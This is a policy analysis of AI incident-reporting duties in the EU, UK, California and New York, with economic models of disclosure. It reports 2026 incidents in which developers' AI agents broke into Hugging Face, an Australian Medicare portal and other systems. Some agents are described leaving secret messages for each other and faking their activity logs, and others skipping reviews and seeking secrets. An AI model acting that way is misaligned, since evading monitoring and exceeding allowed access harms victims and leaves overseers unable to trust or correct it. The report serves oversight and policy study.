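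The EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for these general words. Companies that sign the code promise a first report within 2 days for serious disruption of infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. The breaches covered include theft of a model's weights, by an outsider or by the model itself, so the deleted copy in the earlier example would probably lead to a report to the AI Office but not to California's government.

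Two other promises in the code are closer to horizon scanning. A company sends the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time it puts the model on the European market, and it normally updates the report on its most capable model at least every six months. The company must also estimate in its safety framework when it will develop a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any it has now, a kind of forecast that no American law requires. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it has to explain its assumptions.

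Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by some other means that they comply with the Act, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Developers have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model through an API or with access to the source code. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers who had models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

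These powers are of limited use to forecasters because of their purpose. A formal request must state its legal basis, what the Commission wants to know and why, and the fine for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission cannot simply ask a company what it expects to happen next year. The Act partly makes up for this with a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to a specific risk and ask the Commission to obtain information they need for their work.

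### The British clause

British ministers have chosen to amend a bill already before Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025 to update 2018 rules for companies that run essential services such as energy, water and transport. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that Kanishka Narayan promised amendments on 12 October 2026 on identifying and reporting "serious incidents and near misses" and on proper reviews of serious AI incidents.

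The government tabled its amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow, so the clause does not specify which companies must do what. The government also committed to sharing information internationally only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States.

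Readers of the clause disagree about how far it goes. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. She says officials would have very broad discretion to inspect companies, test their products and make them test their models, and could impose sanctions on any that refused.

The bill could reach a foreign developer through its category of "critical supplier". According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*, regulators will be able to designate a company that supplies an essential service if disruption to its supply would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. Smith gives the example of an energy company or data centre that uses an AI model or builds on an open-weight one, which could bring both the model and its developer within the bill. The bill's duties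 on data centres also apply to foreign operators that deliver the service in the UK, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

The clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks this does too little. HelmGuard, where he works, found its own AI agents skipping required reviews and trying to fetch secrets from live systems. He objects that a company that never supervised its agents had no oversight to lose, and that the government would learn of a near miss like HelmGuard's only through voluntary disclosure. When Chi Onwurah, an MP, asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with an answer.

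Both criticisms could be right, since Smith is mainly worried about whom the government could investigate and Miller about what would allow an investigation to start. If they are, officials could question a developer in San Francisco or Shenzhen, but generally only after an incident. That falls short of Narayan's promise, which included near misses, the part most useful for early warning.

Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the rules' success would depend on which organisations they cover and how they define "frontier" and "incident". She added that reporting would have little effect unless companies could observe what their agents were doing. Her company sells security products, but the point is sound because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

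Ministers have resisted going further. When Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a "kill switch" to let the state intervene if a model malfunctioned or became a weapon, the government replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". The government has not ruled out a narrower version. In early September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

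The clause arrived at the last substantive stage for amendments, and Smith complained that Parliament would have almost no chance to examine it. The House of Lords added it to the bill, and MPs debated it in late November. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), at the end of that month the government still planned to pass the bill, so no developer has a duty under the clause yet.

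### How the laws compare

| Law and status | Who must report | Advance or regular reports | Incident reports | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 and proposed rule (order revoked January 2025) | US developers above 10²⁶ operations; owners of very large clusters | Quarterly, including training planned within six months | None | Commerce Department | $10,000 or a year in prison |
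| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Quarterly summary of risks from internal use; public report at release | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | OES, or another authority in an emergency | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Close to California's | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
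| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Developers that put models on the EU market, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| UK clause (not yet law) | Regulations to decide; may include developers abroad | None | Information on request after a loss of control | Government | Regulations to decide |

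Only the EU now requires developers to give notice of a model before they finish training it, and the notice may contain little more than the fact that a large model is coming. Only California specifically requires regular reports on a company's use of its own models. A government that wanted the full series of updates in the worked example would have to combine these two requirements and add test results during training, which neither law requires.

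The penalties differ even more than the duties. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a single Californian fine of $1 million is trivial, equal to about 26 minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. Californian fines can add up if a company breaks the law repeatedly, and a company that lies to the state also risks its reputation. But if hiding something were worth $100 million to a developer, only the European fine would be large enough to deter it.

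### Reaching developers abroad

California has an advantage that other governments lack, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. SB 53 also applies to companies because they train models, whether or not they sell them to Californians. To escape the law, a company would have to move its business rather than just withdraw a product, and even then the state could try to pursue it over sales to Californians.

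The EU and the UK mostly have to rely on access to their markets to reach foreign developers. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU first. The representative keeps the technical documents and responds to the AI Office, so the Commission has someone inside the EU to deal with. A company can avoid these requirements by staying out of the EU market or leaving it.

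Smith cites GovAI research that found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. She blames "regulatory friction". Developers already withhold products, so this is clearly a practical option for them. But the UK had no law on frontier models during that time, so an AI reporting duty cannot explain the British figure. Data protection, consumer law and ordinary commercial choices could all contribute. The gap between 7% and 11% is a better guide to the effect of the EU's stricter rules, and the AI Act is only one of those.

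Whether a developer would withdraw from a market also depends on what the government asks for. A developer might reasonably keep a model out of Britain if it would otherwise have to redesign the model or accept heavy liability, but it has little reason to give up a rich country's customers over a few hundred hours of paperwork a year. Companies would worry more about leaks and about how officials might use the reports, and a government can reduce both fears without dropping the reporting requirement. The British market alone probably gives ministers enough leverage to obtain a short confidential update, but not enough to dictate how an American company trains its models.

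Another government may be the larger obstacle. The US export licence order of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone. According to University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), users in allied countries had no warning and had to wait until 1 July for Washington to lift the controls. Legal commentators called the order the first use of export controls on a live AI service.

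That order covered use of the models, not reports about them. But it showed that the US government can decide within days what an American developer may supply to foreigners, and in September the government reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from AISI. If it told a developer not to answer a British request for its training plans, the developer would almost certainly obey. Britain could fine the company or bar it from the market, but a ban would deprive British users of the product, as the American controls did in June.

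In the Surrey paper, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. The same approach could cover information, with the United States collecting reports from American developers and passing on what its allies need. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn the United States that unexplained restrictions on AI could push allies into duplicating its work, just as the possibility that it might deny the GPS signal led Europe to pay for its own satellite navigation system. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

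Open-weight models from China are harder to reach by any of these routes. Once a model's weights are on the internet, people can use it in countries where its developer has no customers, staff or office. A regulator can ban the developer from the market, but downloaded copies will keep working. The AI Act exempts openly licensed models from some of its documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Enforcing these duties against a company with no European business would be difficult.

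Many of these models also fall below the thresholds. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, stated that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters for each token and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. The usual formula multiplies these two numbers by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, so neither law would have required anyone to report the main training run, even if both had applied in full.

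Officials may not be able to question a developer in China, but under the British clause they can question the British power company that runs its model. That company would know what it used the model for and what went wrong, but very little about how the developer trained the model or what the next one will do. To learn those things, a government would have to test the model itself or depend on another state.

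Andy Burnham's plan for common G20 safeguards would avoid most of these problems if the United States and China, both members, accepted it. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he wants developers to warn the public as well as governments about the risks of their technology. Each country could then compel its own companies to report and share the reports with other members. The plan would help only if the United States and China shared what they learned, but both treat the most advanced AI as a matter of national security.

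### Compelled speech and federal pre-emption

American states face a constitutional limit that European governments do not. The First Amendment protects people and companies from laws that force them to speak, as well as from laws that silence them. US courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its product, a standard the Supreme Court set in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). They are much stricter when a law makes a company give opinions on disputed subjects.

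A California social media law failed this stricter test. It required large platforms to report regularly to the state on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism, and the attorney general published the reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the law probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express views on controversial questions.

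Somebody challenging SB 53 could make a similar argument, because whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is a judgement on which experts disagree, unlike a factual matter such as the size of a training run. California can reply that the law requires companies to describe their own safety practices for a product they sell, without dictating their conclusions. The legal risk is greatest when the government requires opinions and forecasts, which are among the things horizon scanners most want. Officials who fear losing in court may therefore prefer to ask for dates, quantities and test scores, and do the forecasting themselves.

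Confidentiality should also help a reporting law survive a compelled-speech challenge. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), another federal appeals court rejected an investment manager's claim that the law had compelled it to speak, and stressed that the disclosure would go to the regulator and not to the public. On that reasoning, a duty to report to government, such as SB 53's quarterly summaries, is easier to defend than a duty to publish, such as its published frameworks. This runs against the usual political assumption that publishing is the milder demand.

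The Trump administration has taken up the compelled speech argument as part of a wider campaign against state AI laws. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. In the same order, he told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, including any that might force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

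An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Federal law overrides state law when Congress passes a statute that does so or gives an agency the power to do it, and Congress probably never gave the Federal Communications Commission authority over AI developers. Challenging a state law for burdening companies elsewhere has also become harder since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California pork rule even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

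Congress could settle the matter by blocking state laws, as the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would. If a federal incident-reporting rule is adopted without such a block, California's SB 53 lets OES accept a company's compliance with it in place of the state's own rule, provided that the federal standard is at least as strict. A developer would then file one report instead of two, and California would lose little if the federal government passed the information on.

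## Have developers told governments what they needed to know, and in time?

Apart from President Biden's short-lived executive order, almost none of these legal duties applied to developers before August 2025. Until then, governments had to rely on promises, and developers have kept some much better than others. They have usually let American and British officials test important new models shortly before release, but have said much less about how they train them. In 2026, at least one government learned only after twelve weeks that an AI system had accessed its data.

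### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect their weights and report publicly on what the models could do. They also promised to share information with other companies and governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

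In June 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made a narrower promise to Britain, saying they would give its government early access to their models. According to eWeek, Kanishka Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that AISI had received recent core frontier models from all three before deployment. Access to one Anthropic model then lapsed for 17 days in September, but the companies have kept this promise better than most.

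At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would respond as their models approached those risks. They would share details too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies, including their home governments, "as appropriate". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American, so they could keep this promise without telling the British government anything.

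The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses nine leading AI companies, warned in 2026 that many frontier developers were quietly retreating from their safety commitments, according to KQED.

### Scoring the companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check on the White House promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%). The whole team settled the rest.

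Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies, which satisfied 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. All 16 had described their models' capabilities, which also helps to market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with government. Both had signed memoranda that let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, examine their models. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for testifying to Congress or answering an investigation.

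A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so some of the other 14 companies may have briefed officials privately. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, where publishing the details could help a thief. The credits are also weak evidence, because a memorandum that permits access does not establish what the company shared.

The study is more persuasive as a criticism of the White House, which collected the promises but created no way to monitor them and did not ask companies to publish evidence that they were keeping them. The promises may also have changed very little. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary practices already fitted the promises better.

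*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) looks at disclosure more broadly. This third edition of the index scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build a model, the model itself and its use after release. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, but had to gather the information themselves for six of them, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

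Companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon finished in the middle. Companies tended to publish the results of capability and risk tests but often left out details outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests.

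Part of the fall may come from how the researchers measured transparency. The 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies that had never taken part, such as Alibaba and xAI. The newcomers don't explain the whole fall, because OpenAI's own score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37, but those companies were also answering different questions from the year before. Cases where a company stopped publishing information are better evidence of a real decline. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

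The Index measures what companies tell the public, so a company with a low score could still be frank with officials. On training, though, companies seem to have kept at least one government in the dark too. Wan and colleagues found them most secretive about training data, training compute and what happens after release, and AISI's researchers, as The New York Times reported, receive no information about how developers train the leading models. (Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Index and the White House study, so the two are not fully independent.)

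### Late and missing safety reports

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4o nearly three months after releasing the model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. Both explanations depend on labels that the companies choose themselves.

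Since January 2026, SB 53 has required a frontier developer to publish its report by the day it deploys a new frontier model, which makes some of these delays illegal. Disputes since then have been about what the report must contain. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it had complied and, according to Fortune (2026), said that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the company's safety framework.

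The Midas Project complained again in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

These are a campaign group's accusations, not court findings. But OpenAI's defence in February points to a weakness in the law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves. If a framework's wording is ambiguous, the developer can reasonably disagree with its critics about what it promised, and officials may not be able to tell whether it has complied.

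### The incidents of 2026

It is harder for a company to be candid about an accident than about a planned release. In 2026, AI systems from four developers got into other people's computer systems, mostly while the developers or their contractors were testing the AI.

| Developer and who was affected | Event | Developer learned | Government told | Published | First to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
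| OpenAI: Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data | 11–13 July | 20 July | Not established | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | Not established | 10 September | Not established | Not established |
| OpenAI: a German website | May | Not established | Not established | September | Reuters |
| Anthropic: three outside organisations | From April | Not established | Not established | 30 July | Anthropic |
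| Google: not established | May | Not established | Not established | September | The press |
| Meta: an outside online service | Not established | Not established | Not established | 6 August | Meta |

In cases marked "not established", a developer may still have told a government without announcing it, for example by calling a security agency the same afternoon. Publication dates show only the day by which a government could have found out from the news.

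Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, detected and stopped the intrusion and was the first to disclose it, telling the public on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent was responsible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI announced this the next day, so it disclosed the finding promptly.

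The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

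Even a strict reporting law would therefore not have required OpenAI to report anything about the attack before 20 July, unless the law also covered earlier warning signs. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May. If officials had heard about that warning sign then, they could have asked OpenAI two months before the attack how it was responding.

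The longest delay with firm start and end dates concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's models accessed its portal on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites that month.

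How to divide the blame for the 84-day delay depends on when OpenAI discovered the Medicare access. The company reviewed its models' past activity after the July attack, so it may not have known about the June access until August or September. In that case, poor monitoring caused most of the delay. If OpenAI knew in June, it kept a friendly government uninformed for nearly three months.

Anthropic disclosed its breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement and at least 13 weeks after the earliest breach. Meta's case became public a week later. Meta's model had broken into the outside service during testing by Irregular, a security firm. OpenAI's example probably encouraged the others to search their records, or to publish what they had already found. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

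The other two cases became public through journalism. Mission Local says Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Google confirmed its own May incident in September, after a press report. The public learned of both incidents about four months after they happened, and might have learned later without the reporting.

### Why California's law did not apply

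California was the obvious government to tell, because all four companies have their headquarters there and SB 53 had been in force since January. Companies report to OES under the law, but on 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local found that the law did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German cases either.

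Legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* how an attack on another company could fall outside SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm. No account of the cases in the table mentions a death or injury, and the damage was far below the billion dollars that the law treats as catastrophic.

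That leaves the deception category, which excludes tests designed to provoke the behaviour and requires a materially greater catastrophic risk. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face attack arguably fell outside the exclusion for tests, because OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills and had not set out to make them attack a real company. They could not tell whether the agents had hidden anything, and they expected catastrophic risk to be hardest to prove.

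Better evidence of deception appeared in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit research group, reported that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow had spoken roughly two weeks earlier. An agent that falsifies its logs is plainly interfering with monitoring, so by September the argument for a compulsory report depended mainly on catastrophic risk.

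The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and about 700 agents had just taken part in one. The case that the attack met the definition was therefore stronger than Snow's answer suggested, although OpenAI could still have argued that an attack with limited losses did not make a disaster materially more likely. OES did not publicly change its position, and later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

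The law doesn't cover the other cases unless the models deceived their developers, however serious the intrusion was. Under SB 53, if an AI agent enters a foreign government's health insurance portal and reads non-public data, its developer may not have to report it to California.

Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the companies reported an incident anyway. Developers and members of the public can send reports through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the law exempts those reports from public records requests. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary that does not name companies. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

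A report under SB 53 might also have told the government very little that was new. If the Hugging Face attack had qualified, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after discovering its agents' role, and it announced the attack publicly two weeks before that deadline. SB 53 requires a report to give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's announcement and later technical report contained more than this.

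The law does even less when a company is slow to notice an accident, because the 15-day limit in the enacted text runs from the day the developer discovers it. The deadline therefore depends on how well the company monitors its own systems. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the limit as running from the incident itself, which for Medicare would have meant a deadline of 3 July. Legislators can hardly require a company to report something it does not know about, so they would also need to set minimum standards for monitoring.

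Arnold and Llerena blame the drafting of California's SB 53, which makes a developer work out whether an incident involved deception or raised catastrophic risk before deciding whether to report it, even though officials may need the report to answer those questions. They would require short reports about a wider range of events, including surprising capabilities and security failures. Longer reports could follow for the serious ones. New York and Illinois use California's definition of a critical safety incident, so New York's shorter deadline would not have helped.

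SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, might have worked better. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The bill would have required reports within 72 hours and had no condition about deception. But an incident still had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have argued on much the same ground that the bill didn't apply. The bill's annual outside audits might have helped more, because an auditor could have noticed the weak monitoring before July.

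In August, OpenAI proposed amending SB 53 to cover models that a company is still training or evaluating (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had previously opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A bill in Congress is described by its sponsor as a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to CNA. It would go further in one respect by requiring reports of attempts to evade human oversight.

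If OES read the law correctly, OpenAI had no duty to tell California about the attack, which the state learned of from the news. In that case, the episode is evidence of what one developer does when disclosure is voluntary, and that legislators who wanted to learn about loss of control wrote a definition that excluded the first prominent example.

### What developers disclosed without being made to

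Developers volunteered much of what the public now knows about these incidents, and some of it was very damaging. OpenAI used stronger words than a company that cared only about its reputation would have chosen. It called the July attack a "warning shot" and said, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), that AI agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

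OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research examine its records. They established that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited their review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. The public got a detailed account of what the agents did but no independent account of what the company knew, which officials would also want when deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next tests.

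Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for its source, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its part secret. Its quick announcement is therefore weaker evidence of openness than it first appears. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July is stronger evidence, because no victim or journalist seems to have forced it. In the autumn, Anthropic gave METR access to unreleased models and internal data, but then removed much of the evidence from the published version.

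The best example of early warning was about a danger that had not yet materialised. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattack in the company's own safety framework. Fortune (2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers.

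OpenAI's announcement gave every government in the world 27 days' notice, including those with no testing agreement and no institute like AISI. No law required OpenAI to announce the threshold before the release. The warning was public and specific, and it went against the company's interests by drawing attention to the danger of a product it was about to sell. A mandatory progress update might have come sooner, but it might also have been less blunt.

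Developers have been most forthcoming about what their finished models can do, and they reported several accidents frankly once they had found them. Governments have had less success getting information about training, or about problems that a company has noticed but not yet explained. Horizon scanners most need help with these subjects because nobody outside the company can discover them by testing a product.

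### The eighty cases behind the lawsuit

All this evidence is biased. The table leaves out accidents that companies successfully concealed, and ones they failed to notice unless a victim or reporter traced them. Companies that have disclosed incidents may have had more of them than their competitors, or they may have looked harder or spoken more freely.

California's investigation gives some idea of how many incidents are missing from the public record. The state says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. IBTimes UK stresses that these are OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Many may have been minor, and some may never have affected anyone outside the company.

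The figure appears in a lawsuit under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and did not come from SB 53's reporting system. The suit followed an investigation that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in September and an investigative subpoena in October. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta also says OpenAI gave no detailed information about dozens of the incidents. The state accuses the company of stonewalling. OpenAI told NPR that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

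A government that obtained a full list of incidents could estimate how many were missing from it. Biologists count fish in a similar way. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked. Suppose OpenAI's list has 80 incidents, and outside researchers independently find 10, of which 8 are on the list. The list would then contain about 80% of all incidents, so the estimated total would be 80 ÷ 0.8, or 100. If only 2 of the 10 were on the list, the estimated total would be 400.

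The estimate would probably be too low. An attack on another company's website is easier for both OpenAI and outsiders to notice than a failure that never leaves the laboratory, so the two lists would overlap more than they would by chance. Even a low estimate would be useful, because officials could compare it across years and developers. But they would need the date of each incident and enough detail to match it with the outsiders' findings, and California says OpenAI has not provided that detail.

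## Does a duty to report make developers test less or say less?

California learned only through an investigation that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. A legal duty to report incidents and test results could reveal such incidents without an investigation, but a developer that has to hand over every bad result might run fewer tests. Kolt and colleagues, who favour reporting, concede that a duty to disclose safety results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Developers might also tell officials less than they would have volunteered, as Mulani and Whittlestone warned about mandatory requests.

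The laws on frontier models are too new to show whether a duty to report makes developers test less or disclose less. But economists have studied the problem since the early 1980s, and aviation, cyber security and medicine have long experience of reporting rules.

### Why silence can count as bad news

Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed why a company might disclose everything even if no law required it. Suppose companies can stay silent but cannot lie, and buyers know that each company knows how good its product is. Companies with the best products will disclose. Buyers then think less of the silent ones, so the next best disclose too, and so on until only the company with the worst product has nothing to gain by disclosing.

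Kevin Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates this "unravelling" with students whose grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will expect the others to average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing their grade, which lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45, and the process repeats.

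If developers behaved like these students, a government could learn about dangerous models without a reporting law by assuming the worst of any company that said nothing. But the argument fails if disclosure is costly or if officials can't tell whether a company has a result to disclose.

The cost of disclosure can keep developers silent even when everybody knows that a result exists. Suppose risk is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and disclosure costs a developer as much as a rise of 0.1 in the government's estimate of its risk. Officials will assume that a silent developer's risk is in the middle of the withheld range. A developer at the safest end of that range could therefore lower the government's estimate by half the width of the range if it disclosed. It stays silent unless that gain exceeds 0.1, so developers withhold the riskiest 20% of results. If the cost were half as large, they would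 withhold 10%.

Smith thinks the costs of disclosure best explain managers' silence when outsiders know the managers have the information. Frontier developers are often in that position, because outsiders know they test their models for hacking ability.

### When officials cannot tell what a developer knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained why managers might withhold even information that would cost nothing to reveal. Managers can hide bad news by staying silent because investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the same idea.

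Suppose a hypotheticalModel's risk *r* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and its developer wants the government to believe that it is low. There is a probability *p* that the developer has a test result. It cannot falsify a result or prove that it has none. It will disclose a result only if *r* is below some threshold *t*.

Officials who hear nothing have to average over two kinds of developer. Those without a result have an average risk of ½, and those hiding one have risks between *t* and 1. The combined average is

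(1 − *pt*²) / (2(1 − *pt*))

A developer whose result is exactly *t* gets the same estimate whether it speaks or not, so this average must equal *t*. That gives *pt*² − 2*t* + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

*t* = (1 − √(1 − *p*)) / *p*

| Chance that the developer has a result | Threshold *t* | Results withheld | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 41% | 29% |
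| 80% | 0.69 | 31% | 55% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 9% | 90% |

When *p* is 80%, developers withhold the most dangerous 31% of results. Officials estimate every silent developer's risk at 0.69, which is too high for those with no result (average 0.5) and too low for those hiding one (average about 0.85). Developers withhold much less when officials are nearly certain that a result exists.

### When the developer chooses whether to test

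So far *p* has been a matter of luck. Now suppose the developer decides in secret whether to run the test. If the result *r* is below *t*, the developer discloses it and the government's estimate falls from *t* to *r*; otherwise the developer stays silent and loses nothing. The average gain from testing is therefore *t*²/2, or about 0.24 when *t* is 0.69.

Developers will test if it costs them less than that. If this is true of 80% of them, *p* stays at 0.8, and the government receives a result from about 55% of all developers (80% × 69%).

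Suppose a new law makes developers report every test result but does not make them test. Silence would now mean that a developer has not tested, so officials would estimate its risk at 0.5. A test could move that estimate up or down, but on average it would stay at 0.5, so the developer would not pay even a small amount for one. The law would therefore reduce the share of developers reporting from 55% to zero.

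If the law required developers to test as well, every developer would report.

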